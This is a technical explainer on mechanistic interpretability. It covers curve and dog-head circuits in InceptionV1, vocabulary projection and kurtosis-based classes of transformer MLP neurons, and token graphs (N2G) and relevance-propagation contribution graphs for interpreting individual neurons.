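Unlike the neurons in the DNA networks, these neurons can't be explained by their few largest inputs. Someone who kept only the largest weights of a neuron with k = 1 and no shift on the 12-hour clock would find positive weights for 11, 0 and 1 and negative ones for 5, 6 and 7. They might conclude that the neuron detects numbers close to zero, and they would miss the wave that makes it useful for addition. Recognising the wave requires knowing that waves can turn addition into rotation, and researchers rarely have such a theory for a neuron that processes photographs or ordinary text.

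### Curve detectors in InceptionV1

In 2020 and 2021, the online journal Distill published "Circuits", a series of short articles whose contributors set out to work out the connections in InceptionV1 neuron by neuron. The network has around 10,000 neurons. The journal described the series as early-stage, exploratory research.

The most thoroughly studied neurons are ten curve detectors in the layer mixed3b. Each responds to curves with a particular orientation and a radius of around 60 pixels. Their main inputs are simpler curve detectors and line detectors in the previous layer.

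Olah and colleagues explain how a curve detector uses these inputs. Each short piece of a large curve looks like a small curve or a line along the tangent at that point. The later neuron responds to these pieces, which is why the positive weights between two detectors for the same orientation follow the shape of the curve. Earlier detectors for the opposite orientation have negative weights at the same points. When an earlier detector's orientation is slightly different, its positive weights are often stronger on the side of the curve where it fits better.

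The negative weights may also explain why the later neurons are more selective. Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020), in *Curve Detectors*, found that the earlier curve detectors also respond weakly to curves that face the opposite way, while the later ones, in mixed3b, do not. Suppose each earlier detector has an activation of 1 for a curve in its own orientation and 0.3 for a curve in the opposite one. A later neuron gives a weight of 1 to the detector for its preferred orientation and −1 to the detector for the opposite orientation. A curve in the preferred orientation then contributes 1 − 0.3 = 0.7 to the later neuron's input, and an opposite curve contributes 0.3 − 1 = −0.7. If the bias is zero, ReLU turns that negative input into an activation of zero.

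All ten neurons have roughly the same pattern of weights, rotated to fit each neuron's preferred orientation, so someone who understands one of them understands most of the other nine. Not every group of neurons has this symmetry.

The researchers also compared their reading of the weights with what the neurons do on real images. For one neuron, 3b:379, Nick Cammarata sorted more than 800 images by hand, without seeing the activations, into curves, imperfect curves, unrelated images and curves facing a different way. The strongest activations came almost entirely from curves. Many of the images that activated the neuron most showed clocks, so someone who looked only at examples might have called it a clock detector. To see which part of an image was responsible, the researchers multiplied each earlier neuron's activation by its weight and generated a picture from the result. These pictures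 showed curves.

However, strong activations are very rare. The neuron fires in only 11% of cases, and usually weakly. Images labelled as curves or imperfect curves accounted for 55% of its total activation across the dataset. *Curve Detectors* attributes the rest to noisy images and labelling errors, and many of the images labelled as unrelated did turn out to contain faint curves. This explanation is plausible, but it means the researchers corrected their labels with the help of the neuron they were testing.

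They also drew curves by computer, varying the radius and orientation. Some simple drawings raised the activation to 24 standard deviations above its average on real images. Barely visible changes to a curve could move the activation by several standard deviations. No one would expect this from the description "looks for tangents along a curve", so the description is only approximate.

### Rebuilding the neurons by hand

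People who understand how a neuron's weights work should be able to write a working set themselves. The Circuits researchers tried this with the curve detectors, using a small Python program to fill in the weights of hundreds of neurons across five layers (Olah, 2020, *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*). Edge detectors feed into line detectors, line detectors feed into small-curve detectors, and both line and small-curve detectors feed into the final curve detectors. The circuit has around 50,000 parameters, too many to choose one at a time, but a few patterns determine most of them because of the rotational symmetry.

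*Curve Circuits* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2021) compared the hand-made neurons with the originals on computer-drawn curves and found that they responded similarly across a range of radii and orientations. This is better evidence than a plausible explanation of the largest weights, because a mistake in the explanation would probably have produced neurons that didn't work.

Still, this evidence covers only curves. The hand-made neurons didn't handle colour and texture as well as the originals. The originals also have many small weights whose purpose Olah and colleagues say they don't understand. If some of these weights made a neuron respond to a rare, unrelated kind of image, a comparison on drawings of curves would not reveal it.

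The curve detectors were easier to explain than most neurons in InceptionV1 because they are only a few layers from the pixels. Researchers could follow every connection back to the image, and each step had a simple geometric meaning. They could also draw as many test images as they liked, which is harder for a neuron that responds to dogs.

### Dog heads facing left and right

The dog-head circuit spans four layers in a later part of InceptionV1. The network has to tell apart about a hundred breeds of dog, and many of its neurons respond to parts of dogs. Olah and colleagues found that some of these neurons form two mirrored pathways, one for heads facing left and one for heads facing right. In each layer, neurons in one pathway inhibit their counterparts in the other. At the end, both pathways excite neurons that respond to a dog's head whichever way it faces.

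The positions of the weights fit this account. In one pair of neurons that respond to a head together with a neck, each neuron has positive weights for the head only on the side where the head should be. The final neurons respond to left-facing and right-facing heads at different positions, so the snout ends up in the same place either way.

The researchers were surprised that training had produced something so orderly, since the network could have detected some mixture of eyes, fur and snout regardless of their arrangement. The final neurons also have more direct connections from parts of the head, so the two pathways don't fully explain them.

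The mutual inhibition makes the final neurons respond a little like an "either but not both" rule. If the inhibition were as strong as the excitation, they would work like the texture-boundary detectors, and equal evidence for a left-facing and a right-facing head would cancel out. If the inhibition were half as strong as the excitation, both together would give 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, the same as either alone.

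The expanded weight from the evidence for a left-facing head to the final neuron would be 0 in the first case and 0.5 in the second, even though a left-facing head on its own would have the same effect in both.

Olah reports one experiment on this part of the network. When the researchers removed the neuron for right-facing heads with necks, the network misclassified animals that faced right. So the network uses this neuron in the way its connections suggest. The experiment doesn't test whether the pathways inhibit each other. The evidence for that is the signs of the weights.

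The researchers had no formula or expert rules from which to predict the two pathways. They could follow the connections because they had already labelled the neurons at each step, using generated images and photographs from the dataset. The circuit would have been much harder to follow through neurons that respond to several unrelated things. InceptionV1 has such neurons, including the one for cats and cars, and it also spreads information about cars across several neurons that mainly detect dogs.

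### Labour and selection

*Curve Detectors* describes a study of ten neurons that was expected to take a week but took months. According to the paper, the basics were clear at first glance from generated images and examples, so most of this time went into checking the explanation and filling in details. At that rate, nobody could check all 10,000 neurons of InceptionV1 equally carefully, and current language models have far more.

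The researchers also chose these neurons partly because they expected to be able to explain them. *Curve Detectors* gives the reasons: artificial curves are easy to draw, the neurons are close to the pixels, and curve detection is a modest step up from edge detection, which few people dispute. Choosing such neurons is a sensible way to test whether weights can explain a neuron at all, but it doesn't show how often they can.

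*High-Low Frequency Detectors* describes neurons that nobody had expected, which counters the worry that researchers only succeed with neurons whose purpose they could have guessed in advance. While going through the early layers systematically, researchers found fifteen neurons in the layer mixed3a that respond to fine patterns on one side and coarse patterns on the other. These neurons probably help the network find the edges of objects against a blurred background. Olah and colleagues say that all seven of their tests for curve detectors also work on these neurons, with small changes.

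The best indication of the approach's progress is Olah's 2020 estimate that the group understood around 3,000 of about 10,000 neurons quite well, including about 80% of the neurons in the early layers. The share they understood must have been much lower in the later layers. The estimate also depends on the researchers' own judgement of what counts as understanding. Olah added that no one yet understood any non-trivial neural network as a whole.

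Even a well-studied neuron can be hard to label. Neuron 4a:406, one layer after the curve detectors, at first looked like a detector for upward-facing curves that also responded, confusingly, at two other angles. Photographs from the dataset showed that it responds to the tops of cups and pans seen at an angle. *Curve Detectors* describes it as a detector for tilted circles in three dimensions, but acknowledges that the label is a matter of judgement.

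*Curve Detectors* noted that the ten curve detectors leave two large gaps in the range of orientations. Other neurons that respond to two orientations at once help fill these gaps. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) trained sparse autoencoders on the first five layers and found additional curve features that don't correspond to any neuron in the known family. Each of these features combines several neurons, so it can't be found by inspecting neurons one at a time.

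Even a correct account of every recognisable curve neuron would therefore have left out part of how the layer represents curves, though this finding doesn't refute the explanation of the ten original neurons. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* also found that at least some neurons that nobody had been able to interpret contribute to interpretable features.

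## What do a language model neuron's weights say about it?

A transformer neuron's weights refer to coordinates of the residual stream, which have no meaning of their own. But multiplying a weight vector by the unembedding turns it into a list of token scores:

z = wU

Here w is the weight vector, U is the unembedding with one column per token, and z has one score per token. This operation is called vocabulary projection. Suppose the stream has three dimensions, the vocabulary has five tokens, and a neuron's output vector is (1.5, 0.5, 0):

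| Token | Column of U | Score |
|---|---|---|
| coffee | (2, 1, 0) | 3.5 |
| tea | (2, 0, 1) | 3.0 |
| the | (0, 0, −1) | 0 |
| Monday | (0, −1, 2) | −0.5 |
| ran | (−1, 1, 0) | −1.0 |

The neuron seems to promote drinks. If its activation is 0.4, it adds 0.4 × 3.5 = 1.4 to the score of "coffee" and nothing to the score of "the". The model exponentiates the scores to get probabilities, so this multiplies the odds of "coffee" relative to "the" by e^1.4, or about 4. A different positive activation would change the size of the neuron's effects on the scores but not the order of the tokens ranked by those effects.

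Only differences between scores affect the tokens' probabilities. A neuron that added 3 to every score would leave the probabilities unchanged, and a token with a positive score can become less likely. If the model were already almost certain of "coffee", this neuron would make "tea" slightly less likely, because "coffee" gains more.

### MLP layers as key-value memories

The method comes from comparing MLP layers to a kind of lookup table. Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, call a neuron's input weights its key and its output weights its value. The layer compares the stream with every key and adds up the values in proportion to how well their keys match. An earlier design called a neural memory does almost the same, but its proportions always add up to 1. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse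 Autoencoders* (2025) still describes the layer this way.

If the comparison is right, each key should respond to some pattern in the text, and its value should favour the tokens that usually follow that pattern. To test the keys, the researchers sampled 160 neurons from a 16-layer model and found the 25 sentence beginnings that activated each one most. Graduate students who read these found at least one pattern for every neuron and an average of 3.6, which suggests that many of the neurons are polysemantic, although some of the patterns may be variations on one theme. In the lower layers, a neuron's examples often shared their last word. From layer 10 upwards, they more often shared a topic, such as television shows.

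The researchers projected each neuron's output weights onto the vocabulary and compared the top token with the next word in the example that activated the neuron most strongly. The two almost never matched in layers 1 to 10. From layer 11 the rate rose to 3.5%, compared with 0.0004% for a random guess. The output weights of later neurons therefore carry some information about the next word, though their top token rarely matched it. The test is strict because it uses only one example per neuron. Among the 100 neurons with the most concentrated predictions, 46 had a top token that matched the next word in at least one of their top 50 examples.

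A list of tokens can also be informative without containing the exact next word. Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space*, asked graduate students to look for patterns in the 30 highest-scoring tokens of individual output vectors. One GPT-2 vector had "drinks", "coffee", "tea" and "soda" near the top. In GPT-2 small, 37% of the top tokens fit a pattern, compared with 16% for random vectors with the same mean and standard deviation. People evidently find patterns in noise too, so a readable list doesn't prove that a neuron has a single purpose. The difference was clearer for patterns of meaning, which covered 24.9% of the top tokens for real vectors and 4% for random ones.

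The students needed 8.5 minutes per vector. At that rate, one person would need about 5,200 hours to go through all 36,864 neurons in GPT-2 small.

The same researchers also tested whether the lists reflect what the neurons do. They picked ten GPT-2 neurons that promote words such as "safe" and "thank" and fixed their activations at a high value. On prompts that tend to produce very toxic text, the share of toxic completions fell from 58.5% to 30.8%. The model also became worse at predicting text, with its perplexity rising from 21.7 to 25.3.

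### Projecting the input weights

In *Analyzing Transformers in Embedding Space*, Dar, Geva and colleagues (2022) extended the method to input weights. They scored each token by the dot product of its embedding with the neuron's input weights, and took the highest-scoring tokens as a guess at what makes the neuron fire.

Comparing the two lists shows whether a neuron promotes the kind of word it responds to. For about 5% of the neurons in GPT-2 medium, the top 100 tokens for the input weights and the top 100 for the output weights have at least 15 tokens in common. Two random lists of that length would share 0.2 tokens on average. Neurons with this much overlap often relate to a single topic, such as months or the media. The other 95% have less overlap, so one list is usually a poor guide to the other.

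Dar and colleagues also trained GPT-2 small to classify film reviews as positive or negative, then projected the changes in its weights onto the vocabulary. The changes in the neurons' input weights often gave words like "amazing", "masterpiece" and "incompetence". The changes in their output weights did not, even though both came from the same training, so vocabulary projection can make one side of a layer readable without the other.

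### Which layers and models does it work for?

Projected output weights show only a neuron's direct effect on the token scores. A neuron in an early layer may mainly pass information to later layers, so its top tokens can accurately describe its direct effect even though that effect hardly matters.

Geva and colleagues suggested another explanation for the poor results in lower layers in their 2020 paper. Lower layers may represent information in different directions from upper ones. The unembedding would then be the wrong matrix to read them with. The researchers call it naive to assume that all layers use the same directions. In their 2022 study, they found readable lists in every layer of both models they examined, but a list can be readable without describing what the neuron does.

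Input weights raise a further problem because the residual stream changes with depth, from an embedding of the current token to a prediction of the next one. A first-layer neuron should therefore be easier to understand through the embedding matrix, and a last-layer neuron through the unembedding matrix.

Some models, including GPT-2, use the same numbers for the embedding and unembedding matrices, which are then called tied. Researchers can therefore project weights in early layers with the same matrix, but the result is ambiguous. If a neuron's input weights match "coffee", it may respond when the current word is "coffee" or when "coffee" is a likely next word. In a model with separate, or untied, matrices, the two projections can differ, and the researcher has to choose one.

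Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva (2026) chose their layers accordingly in *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space*. They studied layers 4 and 18 in Gemma-2-2B, which has tied embedding and unembedding matrices. In Llama-3.1-8B, they studied only layers 18 and 22, where the residual stream is closest to the unembedding directions.

The method also requires the model to turn the stream into token scores with a single matrix. Dar and colleagues point out that BERT, RoBERTa and T5 have a nonlinear function between the stream and the scores, so the method has no exact justification for them.

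### Sorting neurons by the shape of their scores

Nobody can read 50,000 scores for each of 100,000 neurons. But a few statistics of z can show whether a neuron affects a handful of tokens or most of the vocabulary. Let μ be the mean of the scores and s their standard deviation. Then:

variance = average of (score − μ)²

skew = average of ((score − μ) / s)³

kurtosis = average of ((score − μ) / s)⁴

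Variance measures how spread out the scores are. Skew is positive if the extreme scores are mostly high and negative if they are mostly low. Kurtosis is large if a few scores lie very far from the rest, because the fourth power makes these scores dominate the average. A normal distribution has a skew of 0 and a kurtosis of 3.

Consider three neurons in a model with 100 tokens:

| Scores | Variance | Skew | Kurtosis |
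|---|---|---|---|
| 10 for two tokens, 0 for the rest | 1.96 | 6.9 | 48 |
| −10 for two tokens, 0 for the rest | 1.96 | −6.9 | 48 |
| 2 for half the tokens, −2 for the other half | 4 | 0 | 1 |

These correspond to three classes that Gurnee and colleagues found in GPT-2 medium. Prediction neurons, like the one in the first row, promote a small set of tokens. One such neuron raises the scores of whole numbers between 1700 and 2050, which are mostly years. Suppression neurons lower the scores of a small set of tokens, such as those that contain an opening bracket. Partition neurons divide most of the vocabulary into two groups, for example by promoting tokens that begin with a space and suppressing those that don't.

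Kurtosis doesn't depend on the length of the output vector, so a strong neuron and a weak one can have the same kurtosis. It also doesn't depend on what the tokens mean. The first neuron in the table would have a kurtosis of 48 whether its two tokens were "tea" and "coffee" or "tea" and "Monday".

Avrahamy and colleagues nevertheless found that high kurtosis often goes with a single coherent concept. They compared neurons that earlier researchers had linked to particular concepts with random neurons from the same layers. The median concept neuron had a higher kurtosis than 90% of the random neurons in Llama-2-7B and 95% in OLMo-7B. The comparison is partly circular, since the concept neurons were already known for having coherent vocabulary projections. However, removing them makes the model worse at producing knowledge about their concepts, which is independent evidence that they matter.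 Avrahamy and colleagues use kurtosis as the basis for ROTATE, a method for splitting neurons.

### Neurons that reappear across training runs

Gurnee and colleagues originally wanted to know whether the same neurons appear each time someone trains a model. They ran 100 million tokens through five copies of GPT-2 medium that had been trained from different random starting weights. For each neuron in the first copy, they found the neuron in each other copy whose activations correlated most strongly with it. They then subtracted the best correlation they could get with random mixtures of neurons. They called a neuron universal if the difference averaged more than 0.5 across the other four copies.

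Only 1,253 of the 98,304 neurons (just over 1%) passed. The share was similar in Pythia-160M, another small language model, and about 4% in GPT-2 small. The researchers acknowledge that the threshold of 0.5 has no principled basis. Even with a low share, the copies could have learned the same features but spread them over different combinations of neurons.

The universal neurons were usually easy to interpret. Many respond to one word, and for 18 of the 26 letters, a neuron responds to the letter itself and to tokens that begin with it. Universal neurons tend to have large weights and a strongly negative bias, so they fire rarely. In the later layers, almost all of them are prediction, suppression or partition neurons.

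These three classes can be found from weights alone, and all five copies showed the same pattern with depth. Prediction neurons become more common from about the middle of the model, until suppression neurons suddenly outnumber them near the very end. Gurnee and colleagues repeated the analysis on five Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters to check that GPT-2's tied matrices weren't responsible for the pattern, and got much the same result.

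This modifies Geva and colleagues' 2022 conclusion that MLP layers work mainly by promoting tokens. They looked at the ten neurons with the largest effect in each layer. When a token rose to the top of GPT-2 medium's predictions and stayed there, its highest score from these neurons averaged 8.5. When a token lost first place, its average score was close to zero, so other tokens seemed to have overtaken it. But they also found strongly negative scores in the last two layers, which fits the later discovery of suppression neurons there.

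Gurnee and colleagues found that suppression neurons fire far more often when the next token is one they suppress. A neuron that suppresses years tends to fire just before a year, so the examples that activate it most could make it look like a neuron that predicts years. The researchers suspect that such neurons fire when a year is plausible but not certain, and that the model combines several prediction and suppression neurons for a more reliable estimate.

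### Neurons that regulate confidence

One last-layer neuron in GPT-2 medium makes the model less certain through the final normalisation. It has large weights, but its token scores have the lowest variance of any neuron in the model.

This is possible because the unembedding maps some directions in the stream, which together form its effective null space, to almost zero. Writing in one of these directions barely changes the token scores directly, but it makes the stream longer, so the final normalisation shrinks everything else in it. Suppose there are only two tokens, with scores of 4 and 2, so the first has a probability of 88%. If the neuron doubles the number by which the normalisation divides, the scores become 2 and 1, which keeps the tokens in the same order but lowers the first one's probability to 73%.

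*Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (2024) turns this into a test that uses only the weights, by calculating what fraction of the output vector's length lies in the effective null space. The neurons with the largest fractions also had the largest measured effects through normalisation. The researchers found such neurons in several model families.

Gurnee and colleagues also found a neuron in the previous layer whose output vector points in almost the opposite direction, with a cosine of −0.89. When they fixed its activation at higher values, the model became more certain. The two neurons may control a shared direction for overall confidence.

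*Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* describes a second group, called token frequency neurons, which change how closely the model's predictions follow the general frequency of tokens. That frequency is roughly what a model would predict without any context. These neurons' output weights do affect token scores, in a pattern that depends on how common the tokens are. A list of top tokens could therefore be hard to interpret unless the reader thinks to check their frequency.

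### Enrichment and depletion neurons

The input and output weights of a neuron can also be compared directly, without any tokens. The cosine between the two vectors is

cos(w_in, w_out) = (w_in · w_out) / (length of w_in × length of w_out)

In the simplest case, a ReLU neuron with a cosine near 1 strengthens the direction it detects. If the stream is (3, 1), w_in is (1, 0) and w_out is (0.5, 0), the activation is 3 and the stream becomes (4.5, 1). Gerstner and Schütze call this enrichment. If w_out is (−0.5, 0) instead, the stream becomes (1.5, 1), which they call depletion.

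Gated neurons have two input vectors, so the researchers use two cosines. They count a cosine as clearly different from zero if it is beyond 0.5 in either direction, and ignore the sign of the cosine between w_gate and w_out. This gives six classes:

| w_out compared with w_in | w_out also along w_gate | w_out not along w_gate |
|---|---|---|
| Similar | Enrichment | Conditional enrichment |
| Opposite | Depletion | Conditional depletion |
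| Neither | Proportional change | Orthogonal output |

When its gate is open, a conditional enrichment neuron strengthens the residual stream's existing component along w_in, whether w_in · x is positive or negative.

The threshold of 0.5 is far beyond chance, since the cosine between two random directions in a 3,000-dimensional stream is typically around 0.02. But 0.5 is still a loose definition of "similar", because the vectors are 60 degrees apart. Only a quarter of the squared length of w_out lies along w_in, and the other three quarters could represent anything.

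Gerstner and Schütze classified the neurons of 12 models from the Gemma, Llama, OLMo, Mistral, Qwen and Yi families, with between 0.5 and 9 billion parameters. In Llama-3.2-3B, which they consider typical, a quarter of all neurons write along at least one of the directions they read. The share rises to half in layers 7 to 11. More than 80% of these neurons are conditional enrichment neurons.

All 12 models showed a similar pattern across layers. The median cosine between w_in and w_out was positive in the early and middle layers and negative near the end. Depletion neurons appeared mostly in the last few layers.

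GPT-2 differs from newer models with gated neurons. Gurnee and colleagues found that its neurons with opposite input and output weights are mostly in the first quarter of the model, and that many of them fire very often. Gerstner and Schütze conclude that models with gated neurons have quite a different internal structure. They may be right, but GPT-2 also differs from the newer models in size and training data, so the comparison doesn't show that gating is the cause.

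In most neurons, w_gate and w_in are almost at right angles. Gerstner and Schütze found several such neurons that seem to check for the same concept twice, even though right angles might suggest two unrelated conditions. Two vectors at right angles can both be similar to a third, as (1, 0) and (0, 1) each have a cosine of about 0.7 with (1, 1). Double checking makes a neuron more selective. A neuron with these two input vectors is strongly positive only if both coordinates of the stream are positive, which is true of a quarter of all directions, whereas half would qualify if both input vectors were (1, 0).

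One such neuron in OLMo-7B promotes "well". Its strongest activation in the sample came after "Oh", where the text did continue with "well".

A neuron's class doesn't always predict its behaviour. The weights of one depletion neuron suggest that it removes "again" from the predictions. But after a word like "once", when "again" is already slightly likely, the gate value is weakly negative and the neuron reinforces "again".

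### Do enrichment neurons help the model recall facts?

Mor Geva and others had earlier proposed that when a model recalls a fact, it first adds related concepts to its representation of the subject. For example, when a sentence mentions Ireland, the model might add information about Dublin. Gerstner and Schütze suggest that the early and middle layers contain many conditional enrichment neurons because these neurons add much of this related information.

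The measured angles between weight vectors show that many neurons in these layers write partly along a direction that they read. Linking this result to factual recall requires the further assumptions that the rest of the output vector represents related concepts and that the model needs these neurons to recall facts.

The cosine can't establish the first assumption. A neuron that responds to Ireland and writes a mixture of "Ireland" and something irrelevant could have the same cosine as one that writes a mixture of "Ireland" and "Dublin". And if the model represents Ireland and Dublin in unrelated directions, a neuron that connects the two would be misclassified as an orthogonal output neuron, even though it does what the theory describes.

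The six main case studies also don't help much, because they all come from the last few layers of OLMo-7B. The researchers chose neurons there with very concentrated token scores so that they would be easy to interpret. The enrichment neurons among them reinforce a word that the model already predicts, rather than adding a related fact.

The enrichment neurons are most common in about the layers where the earlier account places this step, which is some evidence for the proposal. But those layers also contain attention heads and many other neurons. A better test would be to remove the conditional enrichment neurons, separately remove the same number of other neurons from the same layers, and see which removal does more damage to the model's recall of facts. Gerstner and Schütze call their explanation a hypothesis and say they plan to test it with ablation experiments.

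### Context and later layers

Vocabulary projection works best for neurons that respond to particular words or predict them. Gurnee and colleagues found neurons in the first layers of GPT-2 that respond to a token's position in the text, whatever the token is. No list of words can describe these neurons. Other neurons fire when the previous token contains a comma. An attention head has to bring that information to the current position, and its output-value matrix may change the direction that represents it. These neurons' input weights may therefore not resemble the embedding of a comma. A virtual weight that includes the attention head could reveal the connection, but only if the researcher knows which head to include.

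The same applies to broader context. One neuron in the 16-layer model responds to statements that someone or something belongs to a group, such as a person "named as one of the team" or a film that is "among the top ten". These examples share a meaning but few words. Attention has already combined information from several words before the neuron reads the stream, and the neuron's input weights don't show how.

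A single neuron's output weights don't show the combined effect of neurons that are active together. In 2020, Geva and colleagues found that between 10% and 50% of the neurons in a layer were active on a typical input. In at least 68% of cases, the layer's top token was not the top token of any single neuron in it. This can happen when several neurons moderately promote the same token, so that its combined score is higher than that of any neuron's top token.

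Later layers can also reverse a neuron's direct effect. Suppose the drinks neuron from the beginning of this section adds 1.4 to the score of "coffee", but also excites a later neuron that subtracts 2 from it. The total effect is −0.6, so the neuron makes the model less likely to output "coffee", even though the projection still puts it at the top of the list. Such reversals are plausible in GPT-2 because its last layers contain so many suppression neurons, but finding out when they happen requires running the model.

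## What do graphs built from data add to the weights?

Running the model on text can show which words in a sentence make a neuron fire and which of its connections matter on a particular input, neither of which is clear from the neuron's weights alone.

*Neuron to Graph* (Foote, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) describes an automatic method, N2G, that draws a graph of the words and phrases that activate a neuron. The nodes are tokens, and an edge means that one token has to come before another, so the graph doesn't map the neuron's connections. Contribution graphs map connections by linking neurons according to their contributions on a given input.

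### Building a graph of tokens

N2G starts from the texts that activate a neuron most. Foote and colleagues took 20 texts for each neuron from Neuroscope, an online collection of such examples. They used ten to build the graph and kept the other ten to test it. The method has five steps:

1. In each text, find the token with the highest activation and delete everything else. Then put back the tokens before it, one at a time, until the activation is at least half of what it was in the full text.
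2. Replace each remaining token in turn with a meaningless padding token. A token's importance is 1 − (activation with the padding / original activation).
3. Use DistilBERT, a small language model that fills in missing words, to suggest substitutes for the important tokens. Keep a variant if it activates the neuron more than half as strongly as the original did.
4. Turn each text into a path that runs backwards from the activating token. Unimportant tokens become wildcards, which match any token.
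5. Merge paths that start with the same tokens. At the end of each path, store the activation as a fraction of the neuron's highest activation in the training data.

Foote, Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *N2G*, an earlier version of the paper, counted a token as important if its importance was above 0.75.

One neuron in the paper fires on "except" after certain words, such as "everyone". Suppose, with made-up numbers, that its activation on "except" is 4 in a full text. The activation is 0.5 for "except" alone, 0.7 for "here except" and 3.2 for "everyone here except". Only the last reaches half of 4, so step 1 keeps three tokens. Replacing "here" with padding lowers the activation to 3.0, which gives "here" an importance of 0.06. Replacing "everyone" instead lowers it to 0.4, which gives "everyone" an importance of 0.875. Because "here" has low importance, it becomes a wildcard.

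DistilBERT then suggests "nobody" and "people" as substitutes for "everyone". If the activation is 2.8 for "nobody here except" and 0.9 for "people here except", only the first variant passes the cut-off of 1.6. The graph has two paths:

except ← any token ← everyone

except ← any token ← nobody

If the neuron's highest activation in the training data is 5, the paths store the values 0.64 and 0.56.

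To predict the neuron's activation on a new text, a program tries to match a path backwards from each token. "Everyone else except" matches the first path, so the prediction is 0.64. "All of them except" matches neither path, so the prediction is 0. "Everyone except" also matches neither, because a wildcard stands for exactly one token, but another example text could add this shorter path. Foote and colleagues leave the wildcards out of their drawings, so a drawing can suggest that the graph covers more phrases than it does.

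### How well do the graphs predict activations?

Foote and colleagues built a graph for every neuron in a six-layer transformer with 3,072 neurons per layer, which took about 48 hours on one graphics processor. The model uses the SoLU activation function, which discourages many neurons in a layer from firing at once and tends to produce fewer polysemantic neurons.

The researchers counted a neuron as firing if its activation was above half its maximum. Precision is the share of predicted firings that were real, and recall is the share of real firings that the graph predicted. The F1 score combines the two and is low if either is low. For comparison, they also predicted firings from a list of the tokens that had activated the neuron in the same ten texts, and from a similar list where the five preceding tokens also had to match.

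| Layer | N2G precision | N2G recall | N2G F1 | Token list F1 | Phrase list F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.67 | 0.84 | 0.68 | 0.53 | 0.17 |
| 1 | 0.64 | 0.82 | 0.65 | 0.44 | 0.18 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.75 | 0.55 | 0.37 | 0.17 |
| 3 | 0.45 | 0.71 | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.18 |
| 4 | 0.39 | 0.66 | 0.38 | 0.28 | 0.18 |
| 5 | 0.38 | 0.68 | 0.37 | 0.27 | 0.28 |

The graphs beat both lists in every layer, so the context they record is useful. But in the last layer, about six in ten predicted firings were wrong on average. Neurons in later layers tend to respond to more abstract concepts, which people can express in many words. A graph built from ten texts will miss most of these words because it only matches exact tokens.

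The test texts also came from the 20 texts that activate each neuron most, and precision could be much lower on ordinary text. Suppose a graph correctly predicts 80% of a neuron's firings and wrongly predicts a firing on one in 1,000 of the tokens where the neuron doesn't fire. Then 89% of the predicted firings are real if the neuron fires on 1% of tokens, but only 7% are real if it fires on one token in 10,000.

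### What the token graphs show

The graphs work best for neurons that respond to fixed patterns, such as the syntax of import statements in Go and Python. They can also show context that a vocabulary projection would miss. One layer-4 neuron responds to "category: reptiles" when the token "idae" appears somewhere before it, as in "Gekkonidae", the gecko family. Another neuron fires only on tokens that come after "out", and never on "out" itself.

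Searching the graphs can reveal neurons that nobody would find from a list of words. Foote and colleagues searched for graphs in which the same token appeared both as context and as an activating token. They found a neuron that responds to many unrelated tokens, but only when those tokens are part of a sequence that has already appeared in the text.

The researchers also compared all the graphs and found 60 pairs of neurons whose context tokens and activating tokens both overlapped by more than 90%. One pair, from layers 1 and 4, had identical graphs. The researchers suggest that superposition may have spread a feature over several neurons. Alternatively, if the model was trained with dropout, which switches off neurons at random, training may have rewarded spare copies. The graphs can't show whether the neurons in a pair have the same function, because two neurons with the same graph could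 have completely different output weights.

Token graphs in general treat everything between the text and the neuron as a black box, so a graph can be correct without explaining how the model recognises the pattern.

*Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) used an improved version of N2G to describe the features of sparse autoencoders. According to the paper, N2G takes much less compute than explanations in English but is substantially less expressive.

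### Branches and polysemantic neurons

A polysemantic neuron often has a graph with several disconnected parts. In one such graph, the first part matches variations on the Dutch phrase "de betrokken", the second matches variations on "a fun, over the top", and the third matches the Swedish phrase "kollegers berättigade". The three phrases have nothing obvious in common, and the graph separates them without anyone sorting the examples by hand.

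Separate branches don't prove that a neuron is polysemantic, though. Because N2G only compares exact tokens, a neuron that responds to dogs could have unconnected branches for "puppy" and "terrier". Someone still has to judge whether the branches share a meaning.

A graph with one branch is also weak evidence that a neuron has only one meaning. Suppose a neuron's activation reaches 10 for legal phrases and 6 for recipes. If the graph is built from the neuron's 20 strongest examples and these are all legal texts, the graph will omit recipes. Foote and colleagues expect N2G to capture less of the behaviour of neurons in ordinary transformers, where polysemantic neurons are more common than in their SoLU model.

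### Dividing up an activation

In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) built contribution graphs for Llama 3.1 8B, a language model with gated neurons. They wanted to find a circuit, a small part of the network responsible for a particular behaviour. Their graphs have a separate node for each neuron at each token position.

A gated neuron multiplies two sums, so it isn't obvious how to divide its activation among earlier neurons. Arora and colleagues use RelP, a form of relevance propagation that they and another group developed at the same time. For each input, RelP uses a simplified copy of the model that holds constant the attention scores, the normalisation divisors, and the factor by which Swish scales its input.

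The neuron's activation is Swish(g) × u, where g is w_gate · x and u is w_in · x. Swish(g) equals g times a factor s between 0 and 1, so the activation is s × g × u. If g is 2 and u is 3, s is about 0.88 and the activation is about 5.3. Multiplying g and u by their gradients, with s held constant, gives a contribution of about 5.3 for each, so their total is twice the activation. RelP therefore halves the gradient wherever the model multiplies two such values. The contributions of g and u are then about 2.6 each, and they add up to the activation.

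For an earlier neuron with activation a, and leaving out normalisation, the direct edge at the same position is

a × (s / 2) × (u × V_gate + g × V_in)

Here V_gate and V_in are the earlier neuron's virtual weights to the later neuron's two input vectors. The other values come from running the model and determine how much each virtual weight matters.

However, an edge doesn't predict how much the later neuron's activation would change if the earlier neuron were removed. Suppose a is 0.5, V_gate is 2 and V_in is 0. The earlier neuron then supplies 1 of the 2 in g, and the edge is about 1.3. But removing the neuron would lower g to 1 and the later neuron's activation from 5.3 to 2.2, a drop of 3.1. Arora and colleagues run their final tests on the original model, so such errors count against their method.

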